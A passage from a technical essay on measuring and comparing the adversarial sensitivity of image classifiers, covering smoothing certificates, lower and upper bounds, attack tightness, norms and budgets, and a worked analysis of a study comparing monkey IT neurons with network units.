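can change the smoothed classifier's answer, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is the same formula that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to a flat boundary. For the smoothed classifier it is a guarantee whatever the shape of the boundary, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

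With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is 0.58. In practice, p is a lower bound estimated from a finite number of draws, so the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level. If 100,000 draws all give the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified distance is 0.95. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks far too large for exact search.

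The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may still have an adversarial example at a distance of 0.01 from the image, as long as it rarely misclassifies noisy copies of that image.

The same is true for a numerical output. If a unit's activation always lies between 0 and 1, its average over the noise can change by at most ε/(σ√(2π)) under an ℓ2 budget of ε. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, this upper bound is about 0.16. It applies only to the averaged activation, and the unit's own activation could still jump from 0 to 1 within the same budget.

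## When a lower bound is enough to compare two systems

Researchers often need to know only which of two systems is more sensitive, and this can be easier to establish than the exact sensitivity of either. Lower bounds are sometimes enough, provided the researchers know how far the bound might be below the true sensitivity of the system they believe is less sensitive.

### What the bounds prove

Call the systems A and B. Suppose an attack on A has produced an effect of size L_A, and a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget has an effect on B larger than U_B. If L_A is greater than U_B, then

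S_A ≥ L_A > U_B ≥ S_B,

so A is more sensitive than B, however good or bad the attack was.

Now let L_A = 0.8, L_B = 0.5 and U_B = 2.0. B's true sensitivity is between 0.5 and 2.0, and A's is at least 0.8, so either could be larger.

A lower bound can still show that a system breaks a fixed limit, but it can't show that a system meets one. If a specification allows the output to change by at most 0.7, A fails, because the attack changed its output by 0.8. The result for B is unknown, because its sensitivity could be above or below 0.7.

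How often L_A exceeds U_B in practice depends mainly on how tight the upper bound is. *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) reports lower and upper bounds on the adversarial error of four networks trained to resist perturbations under several norms.

| Data | ℓ2 error, at least | ℓ2 error, at most | ℓ∞ error, at least | ℓ∞ error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
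| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4.2% | 6.9% | 8.8% | 48.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 25.5% | 34.2% | 43.6% | 64.4% |
| German traffic signs | 32.1% | 36.9% | 47.5% | 58.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.0% | 48.9% | 57.1% | 69.6% |

An attack can prove that another CIFAR-10 classifier has a higher ℓ2 error than this one only by causing errors on more than 48.9% of images, about three percentage points above the error already found here. For handwritten digits under the ℓ∞ norm, the other classifier's error would have to exceed this network's upper bound of 48.8%, although this network's known error is only 8.8%. Mixed-integer programming would have tightened the ℓ∞ upper bounds, but the paper did not use it for these larger networks.

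Upper bounds on a network's steepness can be even looser. For one network, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of 997.54 from multiplying the layers' norms, and 406.72 from a tighter method. The largest value it reports from data is 27.93. Even with the tighter bound, proving that another network is steeper would require observing a value above 406.72 on that network, almost 15 times the largest value observed on the first.

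A statistical estimate such as the CLEVER score cannot replace U_B, because it is often wrong, as *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) points out.

Comparing two upper bounds is no better, because a network may have a lower U only because it is easier to analyse. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) therefore recommends comparing networks by complete verification, which gives an exact answer given enough time. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) calls one network "strictly more robust" than another if its outputs span a smaller range over the same set of inputs, with each range computed to within a known error. If each range could be wrong by up to 0.1, the computed ranges would have to differ by more than 0.2 to prove which network has the smaller range.

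An experimenter without a useful upper bound can instead compare adversarial density, the share of perturbations within the budget that cause an error. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) measures this share with a tool that can handle large networks within an hour. The budgets at which the share stayed negligible correlated strongly with the smallest perturbations that attacks found to fool the networks. But this correlation does not prove which of two particular networks has the larger worst case.

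### When both figures are lower bounds

For large networks, the experimenter usually has only L_A and L_B. The comparison then depends on the tightness ratio of the attack on B. If that ratio is at least 1/c, S_B is at most c·L_B, so A is more sensitive whenever

L_A > c·L_B.

In the example, c = 1.15 gives an upper limit of 0.575 for S_B. Since L_A is 0.8, A is at least 1.39 times as sensitive as B. This conclusion holds for any c below 1.6, or equivalently, if the attack on B found more than 62.5% of the true maximum.

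The tightness of the attack on A does not matter for this claim. If that attack was poor, S_A is even further above 0.8.

The bounds prove only that c is at most U_B/L_B, which is 4 here. A smaller value needs other evidence, such as tests on networks whose worst-case sensitivity is known. If the digit networks that Carlini, Katz and colleagues tested were linear, the results would correspond to c = 1.13 on average, but to c = 1.9 for one target digit on one image. With c = 1.9, the upper limit for S_B would be 0.95, and the comparison would be undecided. A value of 1.15 is therefore more plausible for an average over many images than for any single image. Those networks were also tiny, so choosing c for a large network involves judgement. An experimenter who does not want to choose c can report L_A/L_B, the value that c must stay below for the claim to hold.

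The experimenter should put extra effort into attacking B, the system claimed to be less sensitive. More restarts, a better objective or a black-box search might raise L_B enough to overturn the claim. If they don't, a value of c close to 1 becomes easier to justify. Extra effort on A can only widen the margin. The experimenter can use a much stronger attack on B than on A, because this makes the claim harder to support. That helps when A is difficult to attack, as with the monkey neurons that Guo and colleagues could attack only through a surrogate.

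Designers of defences, by contrast, usually want to show that a new network is less sensitive than an existing one, so a weak attack on the new one helps their case.

To show that A is at most twice as sensitive as B, the experimenter needs an upper bound on S_A, so the attack on A has to come close to the true worst case. Showing that A and B are about equally sensitive requires tight bounds on both S_A and S_B.

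### Using the same attack on both systems

An experimenter who doesn't know either tightness ratio might argue that a comparison is fair as long as both systems face the same attack. Writing r_A and r_B for the two ratios,

L_A / L_B = (r_A / r_B) × (S_A / S_B).

If an attack finds the same fraction of the worst-case sensitivity in both systems, it gives their correct relative sensitivity, even if that fraction is small. If the fractions differ, the attack still ranks the systems correctly as long as the difference is too small to cancel the difference in sensitivity.

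Random sampling meets this condition for linear functions with one output and the same number of inputs, under an ℓ2 budget. If two such functions of a 224 by 224 colour image have sensitivities of 2 and 1, the largest effects in a million random draws would be about 0.026 and 0.013. Both figures are far below the true sensitivities, but their ratio is still about 2.

The argument can fail when the systems have several outputs. Suppose both systems take 100 inputs. System A multiplies the first input by 10 and ignores the rest, so its Jacobian has one nonzero singular value, 10. System B multiplies every input by 3 and returns all 100 results, so its Jacobian is 3I, where I is the identity matrix. The perturbation budget is an ℓ2 length of 1.

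| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical effect of a random perturbation | 1 | 3 |
| True sensitivity | 10 | 3 |
| Tightness ratio of a typical draw | 10% | 100% |

Random perturbations make B appear three times as sensitive as A, although A's worst-case sensitivity is more than three times B's. Every perturbation of length 1 changes B's output by 3. Only one direction affects A, and a random perturbation usually has only about a tenth of its length along that direction.

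Taking many draws and keeping the largest effect eventually ranks the two systems correctly. A draw changes A's output by more than 3 if its cosine with the sensitive direction is above 0.3 in absolute value, and about 300 draws give a 50% chance of finding such a draw. If the systems had 150,528 inputs, the same chance would require more than 10^3,000 draws. One round of power iteration gives the exact answer for both systems at either size.

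Gradient attacks can also give tighter bounds on one network than on another. Scionis and colleagues scored AutoAttack against the best known attacks on 30 networks. Under the ℓ2 norm, its scores ranged from 96.6% to 99.99% on CIFAR-10 networks and from 93.7% to 97.8% on ImageNet networks. This suggests that identical settings do not produce equally tight bounds, although the scores are not tightness ratios. Differences this small matter mainly when the two systems are close in sensitivity.

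Some defences interfere with particular kinds of search. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested 16 classifiers, most of them defended, with 15 attacks. They found that defences based on randomness generally held up better against black-box attacks that rely on repeated queries, plausibly because random outputs make it harder for the search to tell which changes helped. If so, comparing a randomised network with an ordinary one using the same query-based attack would favour the randomised one.

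Dong and colleagues also found that the ranking of two defences could change with the number of attack iterations, so they recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength. They consider a network that fails after 100 iterations more resistant than one that fails after ten, even if both end with zero accuracy. The difference may matter against an attacker with limited computing power, but the two networks are equally poor in the worst case.

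### Evidence that the attack can change the ranking

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) criticised a common way of testing defences. Researchers used an attack to generate adversarial examples, trained a network on them, and then used the same attack to show that the network had become more robust. But the network might have learned to resist only the examples that this attack tends to find.

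To test this, they trained one digit classifier on examples from an older attack, L-BFGS, and another on examples from their own attack. Their attack uses linear programming to search the region around an image where the network is exactly linear. The table shows the percentage of test images for which each attack found an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ budget of 20/255.

| Network | L-BFGS | Linear programming |
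|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Trained on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Trained on linear-programming examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Training on examples generated by L-BFGS reduced the network's errors by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but by less than 3% when measured with the stronger attack. The trained networks also ranked in opposite orders under the two attacks.

The difference of 0.13 percentage points under L-BFGS is only 13 images out of 10,000, so it may be due to chance. The difference of 194 images under linear programming is much too large to be due to chance. The clearest finding is therefore that L-BFGS, the weaker attack, missed a large difference between the networks.

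Bastani and colleagues' result is open to their own objection, because the network that did better under the linear programming attack had trained on that attack's examples. Combining the two attacks partly addresses the objection, though a third attack could still reverse the networks' ranking. Even if the two attacks fooled that network on entirely different images, its combined error would be at most 6.15%, below the 6.97% already found for the other network.

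*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger comparison, covering 326 ImageNet classifiers. Its robustness score combines a classifier's accuracy under FGSM and ten-step PGD, each divided by its accuracy on unaltered images. When they repeated the evaluation with AutoAttack, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.64. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two protocols put roughly a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders.

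Many of those disagreements probably involve models that are nearly tied. AutoAttack lowered the average score from 0.20 to 0.04, leaving little difference between most models. The averages for different training methods are more informative:

| Training | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (11 models) | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial (11 matching models) | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary (19 models) | 0.12 | 0.03 |
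| A1, a 600-epoch training recipe (19 matching models) | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Under the weaker attacks, models trained with the A1 recipe seemed almost as robust as adversarially trained ones. Under AutoAttack, they were only slightly more robust than ordinary models. The A1 models ranked above ordinary models in both cases, but their apparent advantage was smaller under AutoAttack.

However, the 0.64 correlation does not isolate the effect of the attack. Adversarially trained models scored higher under AutoAttack than under the weaker attacks, which should not happen if both protocols allow the same perturbations. The protocols probably used different perturbation budgets.

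Hesse and colleagues defend their protocol by arguing that almost none of their conclusions would change with AutoAttack, and that AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without adversarial training to below 0.1 accuracy, which makes those models hard to compare. Such low accuracy is a problem for a comparison at one budget, but a smaller budget would solve it without requiring a weaker attack.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* makes a more direct case for comparing networks with a reduced attack. The paper replaced the final layer of several robust networks and measured their robust accuracy before and after, using the shortened version of AutoAttack described earlier. It used the shorter attack because computing resources were limited, and argues that vulnerable images usually fail within a few steps while extra steps rarely break robust ones. It also notes that an earlier study used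 the same reductions. The shorter attack would miss some borderline images, but the paper argues that this does not affect the comparisons because every network faced the same settings.

These are reasonable arguments. The 11 reported gains ranged from 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points, and 10 of them were larger than the roughly 0.5 points that the shorter attack added to measured accuracy.

But the 0.5-point figure comes from the original networks, and the claim depends on the attack's tightness on the modified ones. According to the paper, the new layer makes gradients unreliable because a small change in the input can abruptly switch a label that the layer uses in its calculation. The evaluation therefore tested the modified network on images produced by attacking two surrogates without that problem, and added Square Attack. These are sensible precautions, but they do not show that the attack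 was as tight on the modified networks as on the originals. If the attack missed an extra two percentage points of errors on the modified networks, six of the 11 gains would disappear.

### Matching the inputs and outputs

A comparison also requires the same norm and budget for both systems, applied at the same stage of processing. Some networks rescale the pixel values, for example by dividing them by 0.25, so a perturbation of 0.1 after that step corresponds to 0.025 in the original image. The experimenter should therefore apply the budget to the image before either system processes it. If the systems take images of different sizes, the experimenter can perturb one shared image and let each system resize it.

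Changing the norm can reverse which of two systems is more robust, even when both budgets are typical. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared two CIFAR-10 networks trained by different methods. One was more robust than the other at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 but less robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

The outputs also need common units. Multiplying a system's output by ten makes its sensitivity ten times as large, even though the system is otherwise unchanged. An experimenter comparing different kinds of output might divide each system's sensitivity by the range of its outputs on ordinary images. If A has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a range of 4, and B has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a range of 1, their sensitivities become 20% and 50% of the range, which makes B the more sensitive system. Neither the raw nor the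 divided sensitivity is automatically the right one to compare, so the experimenter should choose between them before seeing the results and explain the choice.

Two measures of output change can rank two systems differently even when they use the same units. If a perturbation can raise A's output by up to 3 but cannot lower it, A has a range of 3 and a sensitivity of 3. If B's output can rise or fall by up to 2, B has a wider range than A, at 4, but a smaller worst-case change, or sensitivity, of 2.

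The choice of denominator also matters for classifiers. Dong and colleagues calculate accuracy under attack over all test images, but the success rate of an untargeted attack only over images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Suppose classifier A labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack fools it on 45 of them, while classifier B labels 60 correctly and the attack fools it on 24. B looks more robust by the attack's success rate, which is 40% on B and 50% on A, but A classifies more images correctly under attack, 45 compared with B's 36.

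### Comparing across budgets

One system may be more sensitive than another at small perturbation budgets and less sensitive at large ones. Risse and colleagues found this with five CIFAR-10 networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently. They attacked each network with PGD under the ℓ∞ norm and recorded its error rate.

| Training method | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
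|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Maximum margin with adversarial | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Maximum margin for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training gave the lowest error at 1/255 but the highest of the four robust training methods at 8/255. These error rates are lower bounds, so differences in how close the attacks came to the true error may have contributed to the reversals. But Risse and colleagues proved that true error curves can cross. For any two separate sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

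Despite this, 12 of the 22 adversarial robustness papers they examined, all from major conferences in 2019 and 2020, gave results for only one budget. Scionis and colleagues found that the problem persists with newer networks, where changing the budget changed the rank of nearly every defence.

Testing at a single budget can also favor systems trained for that budget. On two data sets, Risse and colleagues saw the error curve change slope near the budget used in training. Training might cause this by moving decision boundaries just beyond the tested distance, which would improve the reported score but give little protection against slightly larger perturbations.

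An experimenter should compare the systems over a range of budgets. For a classifier, minimum-norm attacks give the whole curve of measured sensitivity against budget. For numerical outputs, the experimenter can run a fixed-budget attack at several values of ε and record, for each value, the largest effect found at that budget or any smaller one. If the curves cross, the experimenter should say which system is more sensitive over which range.

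Scionis and colleagues instead score each defence by the area under its curve of robust accuracy. This area equals the average size of the smallest fooling perturbations found, counting zero for images the network already gets wrong. The score doesn't require choosing one budget, but it can hide important differences at particular budgets. For example, if two test images need perturbations of 1 and 1 to fool one network, and 0.2 and 2.2 to fool another, the second network has the larger average. But at a budget of 0.5, the second network fails on half the images and the first fails on none.

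### Pairing the test inputs

The experimenter should test both systems on the same inputs, because some images are easier to perturb than others for any system. Suppose attacks on four images find effects of 0.9, 0.5, 1.2 and 0.6 for A, and 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3 for B. The averages are 0.8 and 0.5. If the experimenter treats the two sets as unrelated, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in averages includes zero, because the effects vary so much between images. The differences on individual images are 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. These vary much less, so the 95% interval for the average difference is 0.17 to 0.43, assuming that such differences are roughly normally distributed.

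To allow for a loose attack on B, the experimenter can calculate L_A − c·L_B for each image. With c = 1.15, the average is 0.225 and the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.31, so the conclusion still holds.

Pairing matters just as much for classifiers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used 2,500 images in each CIFAR test, and one CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points with the new layer. Both versions of the network were tested on the same images, so the 95% margin of error on this difference depends on how many images only one version classified correctly under attack. If 5% of the images fit that description, the margin is about 0.9 points, well below the gain. If the versions had been tested on separate sets of images, the margin would have been about 2.6 points, which is larger than the gain.

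The smallest gain, 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, is a net change of about ten images. It would be statistically significant only if at most about 26 images changed outcome in total, for example if 18 became robust and eight stopped being robust.

A confidence interval of this kind covers only the choice of images, not any shortfall in the attack.

### A decision procedure

1. State the claim in the form "A is more sensitive than B". Choose the norm, the range of budgets, the output units and the test inputs before attacking either system.
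2. Attack both systems on the same inputs. If readings are noisy, remeasure the final perturbations.
3. Look for an upper bound on B. If L_A exceeds U_B, the claim is proved for those inputs and that budget.
4. If no upper bound is low enough, put the remaining effort into B. Add restarts and other objectives, try at least one search that does not use gradients, and test B on the perturbations that worked best on A.
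5. Choose c using tests on similar systems with known answers. If the confidence interval for the average of L_A − c·L_B lies above zero, the evidence supports the claim, on the condition that c is large enough. Report L_A/L_B as well, so that readers can judge how much the attack on B would have to have missed.
6. If L_B is larger than L_A, exchange the two systems and test the opposite claim, starting with a stronger attack on A.
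7. If neither claim passes, report the bounds and leave the order undecided.

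## A worked comparison of monkey visual neurons and trained networks

Nobody can compute the gradient of a living neuron's response to an image, so neuroscientists who wanted to measure a neuron's sensitivity to small perturbations had to choose the perturbations at random. Guo and colleagues point out that random sampling is unlikely to come near the worst case in the time an experiment allows. Most earlier studies tested large changes instead, such as scrambling an image or moving the object in it. Few researchers expected neurons involved in recognising objects to respond to changes that people can barely see.

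The monkey neurons are in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Guo and colleagues collected about 20,000 samples a day from it. If they had spent a whole day testing random perturbations of one 224 by 224 colour image on one noiseless, linear neuron, the largest effect they found would have been about 1% of the worst case. Finite differences would take more than seven days for the same image, and the noise in real neurons makes both methods even less practical.

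### Six days of fitting and attacking

Guo and colleagues attacked a surrogate model instead and showed the resulting images to a monkey. The surrogate was a ResNet50 network trained on adversarial examples, with an added layer that converted its internal activity into 21 predicted responses, one for each recording site. A site is the signal from one electrode, which usually combines several neighbouring neurons. Each day's work had the same steps:

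1. Choose a new batch of ImageNet photographs. The first day's batch had 1,000, one from each class.
2. For each site, run PGD on the surrogate for 100 steps, once to raise the predicted response and once to lower it. Keep the perturbation with the larger predicted effect.
3. Show the monkey the original and perturbed images in shuffled order, each at least twice. Each image appears for 100 milliseconds, followed by a grey screen for another 100. Count the electrical spikes at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appears.
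4. Retrain the whole surrogate on the responses to both kinds of image.

They repeated this for six days. Retraining on the perturbed images matters because ordinary photographs show little about how a neuron responds to small, deliberate changes. If the surrogate's gradient is wrong, its perturbations have little effect on the neurons, and retraining on those weak responses helps correct the gradient.

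A session lasted about five hours, and the two versions of an image appeared 25 minutes apart on average. Neurons adapting to a recently shown image are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

From the second day to the sixth, the data for fitting the surrogate grew from 20,000 samples to 100,000, and the measured effect at ε = 1 rose to 2.7 times its earlier size. The true sensitivity is at least as large as the sixth day's figure, so the second day's figure was at most 37% of it. The effect grew consistently over the days, so a longer experiment might have raised it further.

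The sixth day's perturbations had much larger effects than Gaussian noise or mixing in a little of an image from another class, neither of which used a model. Guo and colleagues reported these two baselines as root-mean-square changes, which are never smaller than average absolute changes and are about 25% larger if the changes are normally distributed. The comparison therefore favoured the baselines.

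### Keeping noise out of the average

Noise in the readings inflates the average absolute difference. Suppose each response has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, in arbitrary units. The difference between two responses then has a noise standard deviation of 0.71. Even if the perturbation does nothing, the average absolute difference is 0.56, and a true change of 0.3 would appear as 0.61. Testing more images does not remove this error, because it is positive on average for every image.

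Guo and colleagues avoided this by deciding the sign of each change in advance. For M images, their estimate of a site's sensitivity is

(1/M) Σ sⱼ [r(xⱼ + δⱼ) − r(xⱼ)],

where r is the measured response, and sⱼ is +1 if the surrogate predicts that the response to image j will rise and −1 if it predicts a fall. The surrogate had learned only from earlier days' recordings, so the noise in the new responses could not influence the signs. Positive and negative noise therefore cancel on average.

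Suppose the true changes for four images are 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, so the average absolute change is 0.25. If the surrogate predicts the right direction for all but the last image, the estimate averages (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1)/4 = 0.2. A single experiment can still overestimate the sensitivity by chance.

With this estimator, better predictions by the surrogate could explain part of the 2.7-fold rise. If all changes are the same size and the surrogate predicts 70% of their directions correctly, the estimate is 40% of the true average. At 95% correct, it is 90%, so the estimate would more than double without any increase in the neurons' responses. The sixth day's figure would still be the better lower bound.

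### The measured sensitivities

Neurons' responses are measured in spikes per second, while a network unit's activation has no natural scale. To compare them, Guo and colleagues divided each site's or unit's sensitivity by σ, the standard deviation of its responses to many unaltered images. A normalised sensitivity of 1 means that the perturbation typically changes the response by σ.

They compared the monkey's sites with units in the last layer before the classifier's output in three ImageNet networks. For each unit, they took the largest effect from 100 PGD runs of 250 steps, each with a different random start. They searched separately for increases and decreases. They started with a budget of 2ε and then reduced it to ε, which helped the search avoid poor local maxima. They also reduced the step size whenever the search stopped making progress.

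| | Monkey sites | Network units |
|---|---|---|
| Source of gradients | Surrogate model | The network itself |
| Search | 100 steps in each direction | Best of 100 runs of 250 steps |
| Output readings | Noisy | Exact |
| Likely error in the estimate | Too low, from the surrogate and wrong signs | Too low, from any maximum the search missed |

Units in a standard ResNet50 were about ten times as sensitive as the neurons. Units in two networks trained on adversarial examples, a ResNet50 and a wider version of it, were slightly less sensitive than the neurons.

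The neurons responded to very small perturbations. A perturbation with ε = 1 is smaller than changing one pixel from black to white. When 50 people compared original and perturbed images, they detected perturbations of this size with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They were 97.4% accurate when the two images were completely different, so inattention does not explain their near-chance accuracy on the perturbed images.

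Slightly larger perturbations could reverse a site's apparent preferences. One site responded strongly to pressure gauges and weakly to dogs, but a perturbation of size 2.5 made it respond as strongly to a dog picture as to a gauge. Across 17 sites, this kind of reversal required an average perturbation size of 4.0. At a size of 10, perturbed images from the least preferred categories produced 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for unaltered images from the most preferred categories.

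### Whether a stronger attack could reverse the ranking

Both figures are lower bounds, so they don't prove that the neurons are more sensitive than the network. Guo and colleagues argue that "further experiments on these IT sites can only lead to the same result". Apart from sampling error, a better attack on the neurons could only raise the neural figure, but a better attack on the network could raise the network's figure above it. Proof would require a neural figure above an upper bound on the network's sensitivity, which the study doesn't have.

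The ranking therefore depends on how close the network attack came to the maximum. Because the adversarially trained units were only slightly less sensitive than the neurons, even a small shortfall would leave the ranking uncertain. If the neural figure were 10% higher than the network figure, for example, the neural lower bound alone would establish the ranking only if the network attack had found at least 91% of the true maximum.

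The attack was probably strong. It used at least 25,000 gradient steps for each unit and image, or about 50,000 passes, which is roughly five times AutoAttack's maximum per image. It also maximised the unit's activation directly, which avoided the tiny gradients that cross-entropy can produce. Networks trained on PGD attacks also usually have informative gradients, as the first network in Gomes's tests did.

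Some indirect evidence comes from robust ImageNet classifiers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of four such networks under 100-step PGD and under AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points more than PGD did, and PGD found between 85% and 91% of the failures that AutoAttack found. The largest gap was on a ResNet-101, the network most similar to those in the monkey study.

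However, these figures count changed labels, while the neural comparison measures the size of a unit's response, and the two use different norms. AutoAttack may also have missed some failures. The figures make a large shortfall less likely, but they cannot show that the attack on individual units reached 91% of the maximum.

A stronger argument for the ranking is that the neural attack probably found a much smaller fraction of its true maximum than the network attack did. If the neural attack found only half, a neural figure 10% higher than the network figure means the neurons are more sensitive as long as the network attack found more than about 45% of its own maximum. This requirement is much easier to meet. The ranking holds if the network attack found at least as large a fraction as the neural attack, which is very likely given the network's exact gradients, noiseless readings and many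 restarts.

An upper bound on the network's sensitivity that was below the neurons' figure would prove what is now only likely, but current methods are unlikely to give one for a large ImageNet network. One alternative is to compare the neurons with a network proven to have a small Lipschitz constant. A unit with Lipschitz constant K has a normalised sensitivity of at most Kε/σ. If this bound is below the neurons' figure, that network's units are less sensitive than the neurons, but this would not prove the same for the two networks in the study.

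Without an upper bound, the next best check is a stronger search on the robust networks. The claim would be more convincing if more restarts and a search without gradients raised the networks' estimated sensitivity by only a few percent.

The tenfold difference in sensitivity between the standard ResNet50 and the neurons is less certain than it looks, because the neurons seem less sensitive and the attack on them was weaker. If that attack found only 10% of their true maximum sensitivity, they could be as sensitive as the standard network's units. The experiment shows that a standard network is extremely sensitive, but the factor of ten depends as much on the strength of the search as on the neurons themselves.

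### Normalisation, layers and sample size

Dividing by the standard deviation is reasonable, but dividing by something else, such as the range, could change a close result. Suppose a neuron and a network unit both have a standard deviation of 1, and an attack changes each response by 1. They are equally sensitive relative to their standard deviations. But if the neuron's responses to ordinary images span a range of 4 and the unit's span 8, the change is 25% of the neuron's range and 12.5% of the unit's, so the neuron is twice as sensitive relative to its range. Network units that respond strongly to only a few images can have a range that is large relative to their standard deviation.

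Noise in a neuron's responses can also increase σ. If the noise variance is half the variance caused by differences between images, and the experimenter does not subtract the noise variance, σ will be 22% too large and the normalised sensitivity 18% too low. This would make the neurons look more robust than they are.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, used nearly the same measure on models fitted to human brain scans and found that normalising the responses made no significant difference to their results. This is only mildly reassuring about the monkey study, because the models they compared predict the same brain responses, so their outputs already share a scale.

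The choice of layer could also affect the ranking, because the gap between robust networks and neurons is small. Guo and colleagues found that the first block of the ResNet50's final stage was the layer most similar to IT, and built their surrogate on it. But they compared the neurons with units from the layer just before the output, because its role in the network is roughly similar to IT's role in the visual system and researchers often reuse it for other tasks. Units in the better-matching layer might be more or less sensitive.

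Combining several neurons at one site probably makes them look less sensitive than they are. Suppose four neurons respond alike to ordinary photographs, but the perturbations that affect them most are at right angles to one another. Their combined response has four times the standard deviation of a single neuron's but only twice the gradient length, so its normalised sensitivity is half as large. Such an underestimate would strengthen the claim that neurons are at least as sensitive as robust units.

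The small sample is a more serious limitation. The paper describes recordings from one monkey, and the final figures come from 21 sites with 42 images each. If the standard deviation between sites were a third of their average sensitivity, the 95% margin of error on that average would be about 15%, assuming independent sites. A slight difference between the monkey's sites and the robust networks could be within that margin. Data from one monkey also cannot show how much sensitivity varies between monkeys.

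The evidence is stronger for the more basic finding that IT neurons respond to very small perturbations. At each of the 21 sites, the effect rose significantly as the budget grew from 1 to 10, so a few unusual sites do not explain the average. Guo and colleagues also tested three sites on 100 images with ten repeats, and found the same rise for most individual images.

### Fragile neurons and robust perception

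People and monkeys seem to recognise objects reliably, so the sensitivity of these neurons is surprising. Guo and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Primate object recognition may not be robust, and the right series of experiments might reveal its failures. Alternatively, the brain may correct errors by combining the responses of many IT neurons, either within IT or in a later area that reads out an object's identity.

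Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox. They argue that it arises only if one assumes that IT represents object categories sparsely, with a few neurons for each category. If the monkey still recognised the perturbed images correctly, they say, the experiment shows that this assumption is false. They also argue that robust individual units are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

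A combination of neurons can be much less sensitive to a perturbation than the individual neurons are, or much more. Suppose two neurons have responses a + 10n and a − 10n, where a measures the features of a dog and n measures an irrelevant pattern. A small change in n has a large effect on each neuron but none on their average, which is a. Conversely, if a perturbation changes each of 1,000 neurons by 0.01 in the same direction, their sum changes by 10.

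The objection limits what the experiment implies about vision, but it does not affect the comparison of individual neurons and units. An artificial network's classifications may also be more or less robust than its units. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the perturbations did not fool the monkey, but the experiment did not test what the monkey recognised, because it only had to keep its eyes on a dot.

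Later recordings fit their view that a perturbation can strongly affect one neuron without disturbing the rest. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of surrogate on three monkeys to search for perturbations that raised the response of one site, or a chosen combination of sites, while leaving the others unchanged. In one set of three examples, the targeted site's response rose by an average of 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations, while the other sites usually changed little. A later brain area that combined the signals from all the sites might therefore still identify the object correctly. But each experiment typically used about ten sites, and IT contains about 10 million neurons.

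### Why an earlier study found a much larger gap

Two years before Guo and colleagues, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) found that monkeys and people were far more robust than artificial networks, in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*. They altered pictures of human faces to look like monkey faces, and the reverse. They recorded neurons in face-selective parts of IT in two monkeys and asked people to categorise the same images.

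Perturbations designed to fool 14 artificial networks barely affected the neurons or the people. Perturbations from a surrogate fitted to monkey neurons had a larger effect. With the largest perturbation budget, the best surrogate method made people see a monkey in 64% of the altered human faces. A classifier trained on the monkeys' neural responses labeled only 19% of them as monkeys.

Yuan and colleagues measured perturbations by mean-squared error, the average squared change in pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. They estimated the perturbation size that succeeded half the time, using their best method for people and the attack designed for networks. The ℓ2 sizes below assume 224-by-224-pixel images, which matches the conversion Guo and colleagues give for these experiments.

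| Change | System | Mean-squared error needed | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | Networks | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Human face to monkey face | People | 750 | 42 |
| Monkey face to human face | Networks | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Monkey face to human face | People | 550 | 36 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the networks' thresholds as more than 100 times lower than people's. Those thresholds are mean-squared errors, which grow with the square of a perturbation's length, so in ℓ2 terms people needed perturbations about 11 to 19 times as large. Yuan and colleagues also say that the ratio is probably too high, because networks are much easier to attack. A better search could lower people's thresholds.

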